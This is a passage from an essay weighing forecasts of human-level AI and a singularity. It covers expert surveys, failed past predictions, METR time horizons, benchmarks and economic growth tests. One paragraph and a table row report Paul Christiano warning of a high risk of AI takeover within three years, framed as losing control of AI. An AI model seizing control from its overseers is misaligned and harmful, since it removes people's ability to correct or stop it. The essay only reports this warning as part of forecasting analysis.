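Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median forecast was 2040 overall and among the 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, but 2050 among the 29 from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only those 29 were leading AI experts and that the conference group was the most eager to reply. The objection is fair, but counting only those 29 moves the date by just ten years.

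The median year for a 90% chance was 2075. This excludes the 28 people, about one in six, who answered "never", so the median of all the answers is later.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 and received 352 replies. Its test was harder than Müller and Bostrom's because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' averaged probabilities gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061.

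The same paper also says that its experts "predicted 2057", in a passage comparing them with Walsh's AI experts, who gave 2061, and his roboticists, who gave 2065. The paper's two figures for its own experts presumably come from different ways of averaging the same answers. So one survey does give 2057, but as a date for human-level AI.

A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used an easier test, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median answer as 2060, almost the same as for Grace's much harder test. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts, because people with a worked-out view of the future would give an earlier date for the easier test.

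Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and got 2060 from 738 people. (The first write-up gave 2059, before data cleaning moved the date by a year.) In autumn 2023 she invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this group gave an earlier date, 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027.

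| Survey | People who took part | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

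According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written in early 2026, still used the 2023 round as the most recent large one. The best-known expert date is therefore three years old, and it had shifted by thirteen years in the year before that round.

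Only 15% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 replied, so critics worry that those who expect dramatic advances in AI were more likely to answer. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The clearest bias AI Impacts found makes the forecast dates later, because researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expect human-level AI sooner and were less likely to reply.

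### From human-level AI to something more

Some of the surveys also asked what would happen after human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors in the survey gave only 50% for thirty years. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about AI vastly better than people at all professions, and the median answers were 10% within two years of human-level AI and 60% within thirty.

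These answers make 2057 look early for a singularity. If human-level AI arrives in 2047, a straight line between the 2023 answers gives a chance of about one in four by 2057, ten years later. The median respondent to the same survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled 193 fellows of the main American AI association directly about superintelligence, and 80 replied. According to the web page *Timeline of AI timelines*, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, 25% said never, and nobody expected it within ten. The "more than 25 years" option covered everything after 2041, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2057 would have chosen it. The majority's answer is therefore compatible with a 2057 forecast, although people sometimes read the poll as a rejection of the whole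 idea.

### How the wording moves the date

Grace's surveys also asked some participants about the less discussed "full automation of labor", when machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% dates for this were 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. These are much later than the dates for tasks, even though occupations are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

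In 2023, the forecasts for two questions that mean almost the same thing were 69 years apart. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered about tasks and others about occupations, so the gap doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Because the groups were random, the wording or setting of the question must have made the difference.

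Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem further off. Or they may have pictured employers actually replacing everyone, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

Respondents may also have overestimated how long their own profession would resist automation. In 2016 they expected machines to drive trucks by 2027 and do surgery by 2053, but thought automating the job of AI researcher would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. In 2023, the occupations participants most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics. That field now looks like one of the first in which machines do a large share of the work.

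The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts, and one version produced the date 2057. Half the participants named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and the other half gave a probability for each year on a list. The two methods should agree, but in 2023 the people who named years reached 50% after 17 years (2040), and the people who gave probabilities reached it after 34 (2057). Because nobody knows which method is more accurate, Grace and colleagues combined them, which gave 2047.

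Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of means. The result was a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He advises against reporting a single year, which seems right, because a person could legitimately quote 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on which answers they used.

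Forecasts also differ by where researchers studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts depended on knowledge of AI, one would expect them to differ by seniority and citations rather than by region.

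### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a monthly survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

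The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 are conditional on AGI arriving this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the two figures, which gives about 2057. The calculation is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers and assumes a steady rise between the two dates. It is still probably the best current expert support for 2057, although the event is human-level AI (excluding physical work) rather than a singularity.

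The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave Level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. These forecasts are closer to a prediction about a singularity than any forecast of AGI is, and neither probability is negligible for something only fourteen years away.

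*Futures with Digital Minds* reports that the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds central estimates in the 2030s, both in prediction markets and in models that extrapolate the computing power used to train AI.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved the other way in 2025, toward later dates. The scenario, published that April, has AI systems overtaking the best human programmers early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving within about a year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a personal median of 2028 at the time, and by November he was saying around 2030. At the end of the year, the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. These dates are for an early stage of the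 process, and 2030 is still 27 years before 2057.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, shortened his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, or further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

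Two weeks later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel had titled an April 2025 episode with Erdil and a colleague "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", which would be 2055. The 2040 and 2055 dates may not refer to quite the same event, but Erdil's forecast has clearly moved earlier.

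Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was warning about losing control of AI and gave no percentage. Human affairs as we know them would presumably not continue after a takeover, so it would be a singularity in von Neumann's sense, though not in Kurzweil's.

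| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2025 | First general AI system | 2033 |
| *AI 2027* writers, late 2025 | Full automation of coding | Around 2030 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
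| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" by late 2029 |

Patel, Erdil and Christiano are prominent partly because they have strong and interesting views on this subject, so they are not a representative sample, and a panel's views will sound duller than theirs. But the institute's panel answered before the autumn results that Patel found so persuasive.

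### Dates that have already passed

The founders of artificial intelligence were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

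I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would equal humans by 2010, assuming that a brain does about ten trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed early this century, sooner than he had predicted, but they did not match human intelligence.

Alan Turing's prediction was off by fewer years than Simon's. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was perhaps 25 years too early, but his prediction was much narrower than Simon's.

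A 1972 poll included a fifty-year forecast that can now be checked. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for longer. They label the numbers as percentages, but the total is only 62, so they may well be counts of people. Either way, about 60% of the respondents in these results expected human-level machines by 2022.

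The 18 forecasters who said twenty years or less were wrong by decades. The 19 who said fifty years were also wrong, but by less than ten years if Patel is right. The AI@50 poll showed that AI researchers had lost much of this confidence by 2006.

More recent optimists have also been too early. Vinge's thirty-year forecast for superhuman intelligence ran out in 2023. In November 2023 Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years, and that deadline passed last week. AI can now produce mathematics that almost nobody could match, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested this year still couldn't carry out an open-ended research project properly. Musk's forecast was therefore too early, but by much less than Simon's.

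### Convenient dates

A list of failed predictions proves little by itself, because people mostly repeat the funny ones. For a more systematic assessment, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, examined a database of 257 predictions and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Guesswork would produce this pattern, whereas forecasters who knew something about when AI would arrive should have chosen dates around the same calendar year, no matter when they were writing. The experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open.

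The writer Charles Platt noticed a similar habit of putting the date about 30 years away. Alexander offers a good explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Thirty years is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to ask which current project will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

The fifty-year forecasts of 2006 don't fit this pattern, as the scientists chose that horizon to match anniversaries. The surveys don't quite fit it either. The median date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so respondents were not simply pushing it back as time passed. But the 2023 date was 24 years away, and so was the 2050 date that the institute's experts gave in 2026.

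A less flattering theory is that forecasters choose dates that fall shortly before their own expected deaths. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT compared the dates people had publicly predicted for copying a human mind into a computer with the years in which those people would turn 70. According to Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. The pattern became known as the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

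Armstrong and Sotala could not confirm Maes's observation that people tend to predict dates near the end of their own expected lifetimes. They compared each forecaster's date with that person's life expectancy and found dates scattered widely on both sides. Maes had a small group of people who all hoped to be uploaded, while Armstrong and Sotala's database included people with no such wish.

Some forecasters live to see their predicted dates and some don't. Simon was 69 at his deadline and saw his forecast fail. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the date people usually attribute to him. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045 and 109 in 2057, so he needs his medical predictions to come true to live that long. That might be a reason to suspect wishful thinking, but it isn't evidence against the date.

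### Kurzweil's score

Unusually, Kurzweil has made enough specific predictions to score. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 127 of them (86%) correct or essentially correct.

Armstrong didn't want to rely on Kurzweil's marking, or on his own. He split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers on the forum LessWrong to rate them. They produced 531 ratings:

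| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 14% |
| Weakly false | 19% |
| False | 24% |

About 43% of the ratings were on the true side and 43% on the false side. The true share is half of what Kurzweil gave himself, but it is not bad for ten-year forecasts about technology, many of which sounded odd in 1999. Random guesses would do worse, because most specific statements about the future are false.

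Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse when Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020. Volunteers rated about a quarter of 105 statements as true or weakly true, and about half as simply false. Kurzweil had expected household robots and displays built into glasses or contact lenses to be common. Many of his false predictions seem to have been ten or more years early rather than nonsensical.

If the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions drops from 43% at ten years to about 25% at twenty, nobody should be confident in the forty-year forecast for 2045 that he made in his 2005 book. But those scores cover whole chapters, which mix predictions about AI with others about furniture, clothing and telephones. His most important forecast here is his date of 2029 for human-level AI. Many people at AI@50 disagreed with him in 2006. His date is now four years earlier than the Metaculus forecast and close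 to Patel's, though it may still be wrong. His predictions about machines inside the body have been much less accurate than those about machines outside it.

### The sceptics' misses

Sceptics have made predictions too, but people check them less often. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and could only play chess. Just after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

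Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision and learning at MIT, said in 2014 that describing the content of an image would be one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do. He thought it would need another cycle of basic research. That November, teams at Google and Stanford each announced a system that wrote a sentence describing a photograph. The captions were sometimes absurd, so Poggio could still have called the problem unsolved. Within ten years, ordinary chatbots could discuss a photograph in detail, mostly because developers had scaled up methods that existed in 2014 or were invented soon afterwards.

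In 2008 IEEE Spectrum asked several well-known thinkers about the singularity. Steven Pinker, who had declined *New Scientist*'s "invitation to look foolish" two years earlier, answered that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, citing the jet packs and domed cities imagined in his childhood. He added that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

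Pinker is right that being able to imagine a technology is not evidence that it will arrive, and this applies to Freitas's nanorobots now as it did to jet packs then. His point about processing power has held up poorly, because much of the progress in AI since 2012 came from running fairly simple methods on far more computing power and data. He could still be right about the singularity, since nobody has yet shown that an intelligence explosion will happen. But "not the slightest reason" was too strong even in 2008, because Good's argument was a reason, though an incomplete one.

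Hofstadter told the magazine that a singularity might happen some day, but he doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries. He thought intelligence was far more complex than supporters of the singularity idea believed. In a 2023 interview he said he had expected anything close to a human mind to take hundreds of years, but that this belief had collapsed and he found the prospect terrifying. His change of mind is better evidence than most, since he had spent decades arguing the other side.

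Optimists tended to expect machines with general intelligence too early, while sceptics tended to think particular skills would take longer than they did. Both often made these mistakes because they assumed a machine would need a whole human mind to play chess or describe a picture. Sceptics also have an easier job, because a forecast that machines won't reach a milestone this year is right every year until they reach it.

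### Marks for the surveys and tournaments

Grace's surveys included short-term questions that people can now check. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) covers 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at poker. By Levermore's count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected about nine to happen by early 2023, and ten did.

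He also worked out a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers got 0.19, or 0.21 after Levermore's corrections to two of the milestones, which is decent but not a huge improvement on answering 50% every time. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or two thirds as long, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27.

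The researchers surveyed in 2022 did badly on the same list. Alexander found that nine of the milestones had happened earlier than they expected and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. They expected AI to play poker at world championship level in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already done it in 2019. ChatGPT passed five milestones within about three months of the survey, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

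Alexander suspects that both groups used the same rule, placing tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away and the hardest ones about fifty. For the moderately hard tasks, this happened to be about right in 2016, but by 2022 AI had already done some of them and was only months from doing others. If Alexander is right, the first group's good score was partly luck. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six if people had always predicted the same number of years away.

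This also makes the fall from 2060 to 2047 harder to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date for doing *all* tasks moved by thirteen. The dates for most tasks were later than those given in 2016. ChatGPT seems to have changed forecasters' general outlook more than their estimates for individual tasks. The new outlook may well be more accurate, but it doesn't seem to be based on a careful revision of those estimates.

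Even after that shift, the researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

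Both groups expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. Combining their answers improved accuracy a lot, but still did not clearly beat the formula.

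The most accurate short-run forecasters in this tournament did not agree about the long run. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought various global catastrophes were by 2100. Nobody has shown that people who accurately predict next year's benchmarks are also better at predicting when a singularity will arrive.

One-year forecasts seem to be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. The forecasters were largely young AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, so expecting it early does not always lead people to overestimate short-term progress.

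The institute's 2026 panel has already had one of its forecasts tested. In the spring it predicted the longest programming task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

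## What current measurements of AI and the economy show

In May, METR reported that Mythos had a "time horizon" of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's best-known time horizons use a 50% success rate. People extrapolate time horizons more than any other measurement of AI, partly because they have doubled fairly regularly and partly because people who have never looked at a benchmark can understand hours of work.

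### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025. Its researchers ask skilled people to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and time the attempts that succeed. An AI model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and s measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. If s is 1, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person a quarter of H or less.

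AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long, and it may finish much faster. People often misread these numbers as how long a model can work before it fails.

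*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes nearly five doublings, an average of one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than METR's trend.

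Estimates of individual horizons are much less certain than they look. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the 95% range for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR has since added longer tasks. The November figure of 27 hours is quite close to Cotra's guess, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

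### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. The number of doublings needed is

log2(2000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months each, the doublings take about 22 months, which gives a date of autumn 2028. The table shows what happens if the doubling time changes immediately and stays at its new value.

| Time per doubling | A work-year horizon arrives in |
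|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 1 year | Early 2033 |
| 2 years | Spring 2039 |
| 5 years | Late 2057 |

So for a work-year horizon to arrive as late as 2057, the doubling time would have to either jump to about five years, some sixteen times what it is now, or grow gradually. In the gradual case, each doubling, starting with the next one, would have to take nearly 1.9 times as long as the one before.

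Errors in the measurements can't account for a difference that large. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That sounds serious, but a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. (He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to better people, which might change the doubling time.)

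The cost of AI development is a better reason to expect a slowdown. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. If that spending kept doubling every year, it would equal US GDP by about 2032. So if longer horizons depend on ever larger spending, they can keep growing at the present pace for only a few more years. On the current trend, though, AI would reach the work-year horizon before spending hits that limit.

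### Why a work-year horizon is not a singularity

A model with a work-year horizon would succeed half the time on well-defined projects that take a skilled person a year. It wouldn't meet any of the four definitions of a singularity. Vinge's superhuman mind has to do work that the best experts could not do even with far more time, and Good's machine has to design a better successor. A work-year horizon might help start Good's loop, since a company could run thousands of copies of the model at once, but it would not show that the loop had started.

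METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes jobs difficult, since they come with clear instructions and a computer can usually mark the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and describes people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce. Epoch AI has found that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects that suit reinforcement learning best.

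METR's November tests therefore included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last.

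OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeed at real work given to them by the company's researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formula converts those rates into a rough time horizon for work inside OpenAI, with each task counted at the middle of its range.

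| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 15 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but in October it was only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents seem to have become much better at occasionally completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

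The calculation uses only two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the later tasks may have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much the same pattern. At 80% success, he puts a METR-style horizon for the best models at 26.7 hours in September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure is about 12 minutes.

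Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading. He is right that they show little about how reliable AI is in ordinary research, but the factor of 133 exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate based on the models' scores on other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon for Mythos that was about fifteen times OpenAI's figure. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR can check whether people were able to do its tasks.

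Unreliable AI could delay a singularity by years, because people have to check work they can't trust. If the 80% horizon inside OpenAI kept growing as slowly as it seems to have grown between March and October, it would reach a working year in about 2046. Four percentages are too little data for a reliable twenty-year forecast, but even this pessimistic reading gives a date before 2057.

### Freelance jobs, one big index and Fermat's Last Theorem

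The Remote Labor Index tests AI on more realistic work. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as architectural plans and animated videos. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

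A percentage can't keep doubling, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of success. They rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold increase in thirteen months. Another increase of the same size would take the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. Progress may well slow before then, because the remaining projects are presumably the hardest. But a 2057 forecast based on AI needing decades to do ordinary remote work already looks out of date.

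The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. In November, Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched that record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

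At that rate, the index would pass 600 in 2057, but nobody knows what a score of 600 would mean. No score corresponds to human-level AI, let alone a singularity, so the index can show that progress is continuing or speeding up but can't predict when a singularity would arrive. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

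Yet the same generation of models does some work that would take people years. Anthropic reports that its new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a project in 2024 to formalise much of the proof, with five years of funding and help from volunteers.

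Formalisation suits AI very well because the computer rejects any wrong step at once. Ordinary mathematical writing has no such check. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Programming skill is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). OpenAI's researchers also told interviewers that agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop".

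Physical work is a larger gap, and the measurements in this section barely cover it. METR's tasks are largely software, and a freelancer can deliver every project in the Remote Labor Index online. Anthropic says its new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". These results are encouraging, but they fall far short of doing a plumber's or nurse's whole job, in a different building every day.

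Automating physical work would also require factories to build the robots. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds that American spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. This doesn't suggest that American companies expect to build robots in large numbers soon, but the evidence is weak because the robots could come from existing factories or from abroad.

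### Nordhaus's tests for an economic explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize, worked out what should happen to an economy before its growth explodes. His model depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs, such as labour. This elasticity measures how readily companies replace one with the other when prices change.

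If the elasticity is above 1, companies use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that it takes a growing share of their costs. Computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, then becomes most of the economy, and overall growth rises. If the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of costs as it gets cheaper, and growth depends on what computers can't do.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes one version, in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. But with that elasticity, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises only as the fifth root of effective capital per worker, so effective capital per worker has to increase about 450,000-fold for capital's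 share of income to rise from 40% to 90%. With an elasticity of 2, it has to increase about 180-fold.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The last column of the table gives American evidence from 2026.

| Before an explosion | What Nordhaus found | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly | Employees' share fell to 49.6% |
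| Capital goods get cheaper at a rising rate | No | Memory chips have become dearer |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Business investment is its largest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes, but slowly | Data-centre spending is about 2.5% of GDP |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Effects on the labour market are small and mixed |

Four of the six tests failed because the trends were moving away from a singularity. The other two passed, but their trends were changing so slowly that the tests suggest no singularity before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the paper.

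Some of the 2026 evidence is more favourable to an explosion. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' pay and benefits make up less than half of national income. This fits Nordhaus's model, in which labour's share falls towards zero, but the share has fallen by only a few percentage points over many years, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

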